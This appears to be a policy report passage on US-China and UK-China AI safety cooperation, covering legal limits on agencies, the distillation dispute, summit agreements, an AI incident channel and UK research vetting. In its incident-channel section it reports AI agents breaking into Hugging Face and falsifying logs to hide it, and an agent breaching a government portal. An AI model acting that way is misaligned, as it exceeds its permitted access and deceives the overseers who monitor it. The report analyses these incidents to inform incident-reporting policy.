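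None of this prohibits AI safety research with China. A university doesn't need an intergovernmental agreement to write a paper with Chinese colleagues, and the two governments can create a separate arrangement for AI, as they did with their 2026 dialogue. But CAISI has no existing framework for a joint project with China, so it would probably need approval from senior officials even for a modest one.

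### Does CAISI have a Wolf Amendment?

NASA faces a much more direct restriction. Since 2011 Congress has forbidden it to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, under a clause named after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind it. NASA can get an exception by certifying to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses. It did this in 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study moon rocks from a Chinese mission. The clause doesn't apply to multilateral meetings.

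No comparable statute appears to bind CAISI. Congress puts the Wolf Amendment in the annual spending law that also funds NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the amendment doesn't name NIST or the Commerce Department. CAISI can therefore propose a bilateral project without first certifying anything to Congress. Congress could change this by adding a few words to the next spending law.

The Wolf Amendment applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps set national policy on AI. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress couldn't restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. If the office took part in bilateral talks with China on AI, the same dispute could return.

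### Political pressure on CAISI and on universities

CAISI's instructions to assess "adversary AI systems" treat China mainly as a competitor to study. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that its signatories called a "roadmap to victory" in a race. Under the plan, CAISI is to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. A CAISI official could still propose a joint project with a Chinese institute, but would have to explain why CAISI should help an organisation from a country it treats as an adversary.

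Some members of Congress want to cut research ties by law. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have banned Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organisations, but it made no progress that year. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions, even if they had only co-written a paper. The House included it in its version of the annual defence bill in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

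A failed bill can still influence behaviour. A young scientist who depends on federal grants might avoid a Chinese co-author now in case a later law counts the paper against them. That worry would have some basis, since the SAFE Research Act would have applied to several years of past work.

The administration is also building alliances to protect AI knowledge. On 15 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. It commits them to protecting "sensitive technologies", including knowledge as well as goods and software, from "hostile actors". Tseng (2026) points out in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the declaration doesn't name China. China's foreign ministry still replied that nobody should form "exclusive groupings" in AI. The declaration doesn't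 forbid safety talks, but it makes it harder for an official to argue that technical knowledge is harmless by default.

### The dispute over distillation

The accusation that has probably most damaged trust between US and Chinese AI researchers is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*).

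The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar claims in February. OpenAI's claim was against DeepSeek. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

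Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the claims groundless and urged Washington to promote scientific exchange instead, while China's embassy said the country took intellectual property seriously (O'Brien 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as part of a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

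The public evidence supports part of the American case. Anthropic's figures are specific, and several American developers have reported similar campaigns. But those developers compete with the companies they accuse, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how much any Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding illicit distillation among ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

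Kratsios's memo imposed no penalties. In it, he promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them build defences and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to identify the organisations responsible within 180 days, publish their names and decide whether to put them on the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate. According to Just Security, Congress might add it to the year's defence bill. If DeepSeek or Moonshot AI were listed as a result, it would become as difficult for US researchers to work with their engineers as with BAAI's.

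The dispute complicates safety testing because evaluators and distillers can behave in much the same way. If a Chinese institute sent an American model thousands of automated prompts without warning, as a red team might, the developer would have good reason to suspect a distillation campaign. The two sides could avoid this by registering test accounts and agreeing on a number of prompts, but American officials would first have to accept that Chinese testers should have such access.

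Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Kratsios warned that it lets developers strip out the original model's safeguards. If he is right, Chinese and American testers share an interest in finding out how dangerous distilled models are. They could study this with open-weight models, without giving anyone new access to an American system.

### Who in Washington could agree to an exchange?

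A Chinese institute that wanted to compare tests with the American government would have to deal with several agencies.

| Body | Part in AI policy that matters for China |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements and publishes guidance |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Issues export licences and enforces the Entity List |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models count as especially capable of cyberattacks |
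| Treasury | Runs a clearinghouse for software flaws; its secretary has set out American aims for the AI dialogue |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president, issued the distillation memo and is subject to the Wolf Amendment |
| State Department | Conducts diplomacy and negotiated the science agreement |

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the military, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, only has to be consulted on the design of the system, and the order doesn't name it among those the director must consult about individual models.

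Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models, but developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessments and might not learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the review as one of the administration's most substantial attempts at a formal process for frontier models.

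Keeping individual results secret makes sense, because they could help criminals choose a tool. But the secrecy also makes it harder to share best practices for testing advanced models, which is one of Bessent's aims for the dialogue with China. The NSA, which has the most important tests of cyber capabilities, can't discuss them openly, and Chinese officials are unlikely to expect frank talks with an American spy agency. CAISI could discuss its own published methods, but it can't speak for the NSA.

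The order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI can still publish its work on biological risks and loss of control. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift could be a starting point for a technical exchange. But even on these topics, a Chinese partner might reasonably wonder how much CAISI can promise, because its officials reportedly answer informally to a White House office.

Later in June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster and to protect models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The more the military relies on commercial models, the more reason it has to object when a civilian agency wants to discuss those models' weaknesses with China.

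### Do the limits protect a real lead?

Supporters of the limits can point out that they apply mostly to the knowledge that would do the most harm. American researchers may share published methods with anyone, including BAAI, but they need permission to share controlled information, confidential company data and classified results. Anthropic's Mythos model is so good at finding software flaws that access to it could help a hostile government break into American networks, and even a few months' head start would give defenders time to repair the flaws. If Chinese companies also copy American models on the scale that Kratsios alleges, American institutes can't assume that Chinese partners will act in good faith.

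The size of the American lead is disputed. According to O'Brien, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". That weakens the case for secrecy about ordinary techniques, which Chinese developers probably already know. But a general comparison can miss a large advantage in one dangerous skill, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The restrictions on Mythos are therefore easier to defend than suspicion of all joint research.

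Critics of the limits find their best evidence in cases where institutions have restricted more than secrets. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of US sanctions and barred them from reviewing other people's work, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. Several Chinese scientific societies then turned away from the conference. A rival who sees a paper meant for open publication learns only what it could read a few months later, so the refusal probably protected little. It may also have deprived Western researchers of a chance to question Chinese work on safety.

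The science agreement has a similar weakness. Its exclusion of emerging technologies covers better ways to shut a model down as well as better ways to train one. An agency that wants to share only a shutdown procedure has to make a special case for it, and few officials have much to gain from trying, since hardly anyone will notice if the exchange goes well, but Congress will want to know who approved it if something leaks.

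Clearer rules would remove part of the problem. American AI companies are reluctant to exchange information about distillation even with one another, because they aren't sure what competition law allows. Just Security proposes that the competition authorities issue a public statement, like the one they issued in 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks. BIS could similarly publish examples of AI safety exchanges with Chinese institutes that need no licence, such as comparing definitions of an incident or discussing a published test. University lawyers could then use these examples instead of relying only on their own caution, though CAISI's staff would still need political permission.

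## What have US-China government talks on AI produced?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI risks and promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have also reached an unwritten understanding about other military uses of AI. By early December 2026, neither had accepted a limit on developing AI or announced that the warning channel was working. The talks now involve much more senior officials than the first ones did in 2024, but so far the two sides seem to have exchanged little more than views.

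### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

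The delegations were badly matched. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, while Yang was responsible for relations with the United States as a whole. Officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator came with him, so the Chinese side included people who knew the subject. But a diplomat led it, as is usual for Beijing in such talks, and for him American chip controls were as natural a topic as model testing.

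Each government published its own account afterwards. The Americans described an exchange about managing AI risks and said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and they called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

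The two governments still cooperated on AI at the UN after the meeting. In July 2024 the US co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the General Assembly on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the pledge.

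The pledge was already US policy, as the United States had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. China had not, so the pledge was mainly a Chinese concession, though a small one, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The pledge covers only the decision to launch, not the AI systems that might inform it, for example by analysing radar data for signs of an attack. If such a system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president who believed the report could order a launch within minutes without breaking the pledge. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify that it is complying.

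### The gap before the Beijing summit

Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of the Geneva talks. Trump's early dealings with Xi were mostly about tariffs, rare earths and chips. When they met in South Korea in October 2025, they agreed to a trade truce but did not set up an AI dialogue.

The clearest result of Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing was a Board of Trade, a joint body for negotiating tariff cuts. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the Beijing summit and the Washington summit that September. The dialogue and the incident channel date from September, so the Beijing summit seems at most to have helped prepare for them.

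### Washington, September 2026

Much of the September agreement took shape before the presidents met. On the weekend before Xi's visit, American and Chinese trade negotiators held their eighth round of talks, in New York. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng also discussed AI, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, but officials had already met in Geneva, so it was the first only within the trade talks.

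In New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares the fact sheet with Chinese accounts and with statements by officials on each side over the next few days.

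| | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Global rules | No drift towards "global governance" | A central role for the UN |

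The two sides agree on almost everything practical. The Chinese terms, as summarised in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), closely match the American ones but use "AI" instead of "SI".

The White House wrote that both governments had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials kept saying AI. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump later told reporters that Xi liked the new term, but Xi speaks of AI in the Chinese account of their November meeting in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The difference is mostly harmless, although someone who reads only the name of the dialogue might think the two governments are discussing machines that outperform all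 humans.

The disagreement over global rules is more serious. Guo said China wanted a fair global system for governing AI, centred on the UN, and would also keep talking to the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Each government can describe the talks in its own way while they only exchange views, but if they started to write rules, they would have to decide whether other countries should have a say.

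They also left the channel largely undefined. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what the two sides would tell each other.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent set out American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted to discuss ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as well as the exchange of testing practices and the warning channel. He warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

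According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said the two governments were still setting up the channel. So it apparently wasn't ready more than six weeks after the summit.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is much broader than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less well documented. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese account doesn't mention military limits.

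It is also unclear what the understanding would require. Bessent spoke of "major" military actions without defining them. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation. The second reading would let software choose hundreds of targets after one human approval. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

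Even a human who confirms every strike may have little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Diplomats would need such scenarios to turn Bessent's sentence into rules.

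In a written declaration in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese presidents and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) both describe the declaration, and neither mentions an AI pledge in it.

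Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". This was a change of tone from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

### Did the November round of the dialogue take place?

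The Shenzhen summit was not a session of the new dialogue. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round and were preparing for it within the trade talks, discussing the agenda and participants in meetings and online. He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first round, but the report doesn't name leaders for the second.

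As of early December, neither government had published an outcome, and no one had publicly confirmed that the round took place. The officials may have met without announcing it, or postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A delay of a few weeks would not mean much, since the Board of Trade, which came out of the May summit, did not meet until 13 November, and then by video. The dialogue's place within the trade talks is a bigger worry. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and if the two countries don't extend it, the two men responsible for AI will also be managing a trade war. But the arrangement also puts two senior officials who speak to each other often in charge of AI, which the Geneva talks never had.

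No public account of the talks mentions technical staff from CAISI or a Chinese testing institute attending. Bessent and He Lifeng can agree that their countries should compare methods for testing models, but they would need technical staff like these to make the comparison.

### What an incident channel needs

During a test in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

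The timing of the Hugging Face attack shows why governments might want to warn each other. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report the following month. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital network instead, Chinese officials would have known for about a week of a large, coordinated attack by American software. Washington could not have explained it, because even the developer didn't know what had happened, and the Chinese might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency.

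A hotline alone would not have helped that week. Paul Triolo, who specializes in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA what else the two countries would need.

Both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't pass on a warning it never received. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it normally gives them 15 days, and the reports go to the state, not the federal government. Chinese rules give network operators only hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but they cover cybersecurity in general, and an agent that escaped without damaging anything might not count. Reporting duties would also have done little in the Hugging Face case unless OpenAI had noticed sooner what its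 agents were doing, so companies need good monitoring too.

**A threshold.** If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many warnings that they start to ignore them. If it is too high, the warning comes after the damage. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for example if an AI system attacked a hospital's network by accident and forced it to close. The two tests give different answers for real cases:

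| Incident | Triolo's trigger: unauthorised access in the US or China | Chan's trigger: serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends the Philadelphia police a false tip | No | No |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent breaches an Australian government portal | No, because Australia is neither country | Probably not |
| An agent breaks into a Shanghai hospital's network and shuts it down (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes |

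Triolo's trigger would probably produce more warnings, including some about attacks that stayed within one country. Those warnings could still be useful, because an agent that has escaped from one network may soon reach another. Chan's trigger is easier to defend politically, since few people would object to a call about a hospital, but the call might come too late to protect the hospital. The American definition of a "control incident", which three US agencies adopted in October, is too broad to serve as a threshold by itself. It could well include the false tip to the police.

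Someone has to read the logs, work out whether the agent is still active, and tell the other side which systems it may reach next. Triolo expects both countries to need technical staff for this, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, both leaders should hear about it quickly. The channel would therefore need a routine line between specialists and a fast way to reach the leaders.

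The AI channel also needs staff who will answer calls. After the US shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The AI channel could fail in the same way if every call needs political approval. Specialists who already talk every month about minor incidents would be more likely to answer.

**Protection of sensitive details.** A useful warning tells the recipient what to look for, but explaining how the agent broke in could reveal a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The sender could instead share only the internet addresses the agent is using and a way to block it, though even this would reveal something about what American or Chinese models can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect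 such information.

The channel would work less well for deliberate attacks, which Sisson distinguishes from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. A government could use the channel to report criminals on its own territory, but it would be unlikely to announce its own operations. It might even attack a network and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The recipient would have some protection if every warning had to include enough technical detail to help stop the agent, because its specialists could then check the warning against what they saw on their networks.

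### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and the US restricts which of them China can buy. Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one available to Chinese buyers, who need a licence to buy it. Washington could relax these controls in exchange for safety commitments from Beijing, such as testing every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. Neither government has announced such a deal.

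The best argument for trading chip controls for Chinese commitments is that the US would be offering something China wants. Beijing has complained about American restrictions at least since Geneva, and in return for easing them it may accept commitments it would otherwise refuse. The US may also be giving up less than it seems. Trump said in November that China makes chips too, and that if America doesn't sell them, "they'll make them themselves". On that view, the controls lose value every year, and Washington should trade them while they are still worth something.

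Opponents can reply that the bargain is unequal. The US can't take back chips it has delivered, but China could abandon a promise to test its models, and outsiders might not notice. The chips would also help China build more powerful models, which would make a broken promise more dangerous. And China has its own reasons to prevent an AI disaster, so Washington shouldn't have to offer it chips to do so. Bessent adds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

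Supporters could answer the first objection by proposing that Washington release chips in small batches, each only after China had shown that it was keeping its commitments. But this depends on reliable ways to check what Chinese developers do, and research on verification is still at an early stage. H200s may also be too weak an incentive. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own supply. If he is right, Washington would have to offer better chips, which is what opponents fear most.

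Events in November suggest that the administration wants to keep the two subjects apart. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but Xi still told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

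So China was willing to talk about safety without any easing of chip restrictions, but it gave up very little in Shenzhen. We can't tell from this whether it would make a bigger concession, such as allowing outside inspection of its laboratories, without getting chips or anything else in return.

American politics makes a bargain even less likely. KJZZ describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales and Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, as more hawkish. Lutnick's side lost an ally in November when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia had said before the resignation that its board had no reason to believe secrets were compromised. Even so, any official who proposed selling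 China better chips would now face questions about security.

### Limits for both countries, or smaller steps?

Some American politicians want to slow AI down whatever China does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". The obvious objection is that Chinese developers would carry on and overtake the Americans. The main argument for limits on both sides is therefore that neither country would lose ground if both accepted the same limit at the same time. Even someone who distrusts Beijing could prefer a joint limit to an American pause.

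Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a far-reaching agreement would be hard to reach. He said at a panel covered by VOA that the US is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China therefore has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it in second place, while the US would worry about secret Chinese projects that could end its lead. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He still sees value in talks, because they could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

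The two countries could agree on a shared limit without restricting how powerful models become. In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries could, for instance, each pass a law requiring the same kinds of test. China would not have to accept a permanent second place, and at first neither side would have to send inspectors to the other's data centres. This would also fit Bessent's plan to compare methods for testing models before release. The obstacle is Trump's June order, which keeps testing voluntary and rules out compulsory licences for new models. Trump repeated at the Shenzhen summit that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

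MacCarthy and Schonander propose a less demanding step, regular expert meetings on testing. These would require no new law and no concession on chips, and each country would keep its most sensitive material to itself. Sisson likewise thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home, which he calls "the low-hanging fruit".

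Modest talks can fail to lead to anything more. The Geneva meeting was also a conversation about risks, and it had no second round. Leaders can announce a dialogue and get publicity for it without ever allowing their experts to exchange anything useful. Each new announcement may even reduce the pressure to do more.

But small steps require little from either side, and a single emergency could justify an incident channel, even if the dialogue around it never goes beyond an exchange of views. The experts who spoke to VOA also suggested a fair test for the first full meeting, which is whether the two sides exchange information about recent incidents, their safety practices and their own risk assessments. Even a public statement that they had done so would be more than the Geneva talks produced.

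### The Chinese case for cooperation

At a round table in Shenzhen on 7 November, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, asked why AI couldn't be mainly a field of cooperation, in which the two countries compete within limits and both gain. He said it would be absurd to approach such an intelligent technology with attitudes as stupid as fear, suspicion and hostility. He urged both governments to stop stretching the idea of national security and to remove barriers to scientific and educational exchange, as 吳 reports in *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕* for the Hong Kong news site HK01.

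Other Chinese scholars put the complaint more sharply. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the US seems to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said the new chip restrictions could damage relations and that Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with them.

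The Chinese argument is strongest where cooperation depends on contact between researchers. Two governments can't compare safety tests in any depth if their scientists can't meet, and a Chinese researcher who has just been turned away from an American conference may not want to explain his methods to an American official. The US is also trying to slow China's AI industry while asking China to help make AI safer, and many Chinese officials probably doubt that the request is sincere.

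The American reply is that the security concerns are real. The same chips can train a medical model or a military one, and US companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models on a huge scale. Besides, China would benefit from a warning about a runaway AI agent whether or not it could buy Nvidia's best chips. In appealing for wider cooperation, Cui doesn't explain how the US could cooperate more widely without also helping China's armed forces.

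This reply is convincing when applied to meetings and an incident channel, and China's conduct in November supports it. It is weaker as a defence of restrictions on ordinary scientific contact. Washington could keep all its chip controls and still make it easier for Chinese safety researchers to get visas and attend conferences, which would make Bessent's plan to compare testing methods easier to carry out.

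## What stops UK institutes and researchers from working with China?

The UK has no general ban on researchers working with Chinese colleagues on AI. A university that wants a Chinese partner faces both official advice and binding rules, and officials judge most of the difficult cases individually. The government is more selective about the research it supports. In November 2025 it agreed with China on four fields for joint work, and AI wasn't among them.

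The rules affect a lot of existing research. A quarter of the UK's AI research collaborations are with China, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China*. Wonkhe's *UUKi and the British Council consolidate what we know* reports that AI is the ninth-largest topic of UK-China collaboration.

### Official advice and university checks

A British researcher who wants to work with a Chinese partner usually starts with their own university. Since 2019 universities have worked with Trusted Research, a security advice campaign run by part of MI5, the UK's domestic security service. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ben Moore, speaking for universities, told MPs that staff look into the proposed partner, and some search the Chinese internet for military links. Most universities now have a group that assesses risks from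 China, or from abroad in general, and passes hard cases to senior managers.

If the checks turn up a military link or a possible dual use, the university can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), which explains a project's security risks and which regulations apply. The government set up RCAT in 2021, and it began advising universities in March 2022 (Research Collaboration Advice Team, 2026). Researchers normally reach it through a contact at their institution.

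By November 2025 RCAT's advisers had carried out more than 3,800 "engagements" with over 155 institutions, according to the UK government's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China*. That is about 25 per institution in just over three and a half years. The figure doesn't show how many projects the advice stopped or changed.

RCAT's advice isn't binding. A university can ignore it if the project breaks no law, but it would struggle to defend itself if something went wrong. The team is also small for its task. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, called it "fairly poorly staffed" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), and Moore said almost a year later that it was "a bit stretched".

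### Vetting students and staff

Chinese doctoral students and staff who want to do scientific or technical research at a British university must first get clearance from the Foreign Office under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Moore told MPs that the requirement extends even to veterinary science. The Foreign Office decides using information from across government.

The American deemed export rule limits what a professor may tell a Chinese student, while Britain mostly decides beforehand whether the student may come.

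The government can take a long time to decide whether a university may recruit Chinese researchers. Moore described a project, sponsored by large British companies, that depended on two Chinese doctoral students who were apparently the only people able to do the work. The government took more than six months to decide whether the university could recruit them, and the sponsors withdrew. Moore said universities didn't mind a refusal based on evidence, but wanted it quickly. Officials had told him that the government doesn't have enough scientific experts to judge complicated cases.

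Delays matter because British science depends heavily on Chinese researchers. Sam Dunning, of the research group UK-China Transparency, told the same hearing that Chinese postgraduates in science and engineering now outnumber British ones across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, UCL and Edinburgh. A British laboratory studying AI safety may therefore have Chinese members even if it has no Chinese partner. Sarah Edwards, an MP on the committee, warned against assuming that Chinese students have links to the Chinese state or to spying.

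### Sending technology abroad and selling it

UK researchers must also follow British export controls, which cover listed goods, software and technology. Emailing a file can count as an export. Published information and basic scientific research are exempt. The controls mainly concern technology that leaves the country, so a professor in London can usually explain a chip design to a Chinese student there without an export licence. The rules are stricter for anything connected with weapons of mass destruction. Since 2022 the government has also been able to require a licence for unlisted items if it thinks China's armed or security forces may use them.

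Moore said officials have no fixed red lines around technologies such as AI or quantum computing and look at each activity separately. This lets them approve a harmless AI project, but it makes their decisions hard to predict. Justin Madders, another MP on the committee, recalled that the computer scientist Wendy Hall had found British restrictions on using Chinese open models quite tight. Moore didn't know the case and guessed that the advice came from the security services or a government department. Export controls are unlikely to explain limits on downloading a model. Officials may have worried about backdoors in the models.

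The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government examine and block deals that threaten national security. Investors must report large stakes in companies in certain sensitive sectors, including AI. The government can also examine sales and licences of intellectual property. The first deal it blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a University of Manchester licence of vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

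An open research project gives a Chinese partner little to acquire, so the Act rarely affects it. The Act matters more for companies based on university research, such as one selling tools to test AI models. According to Moore, some universities complain that when the government blocks a Chinese investor, no British investor replaces it and the research is not commercialised. He wants ministers to consider funding such work themselves.

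### Secrets and the foreign influence register

The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime, among other things, to harm the country by passing restricted information to a foreign power, to take trade secrets for one, or to help a foreign intelligence service in Britain. Ordinary academic discussion is legal. A UK AISI tester could commit a crime by secretly giving a Chinese agency the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but an exchange that ministers had approved would be treated differently.

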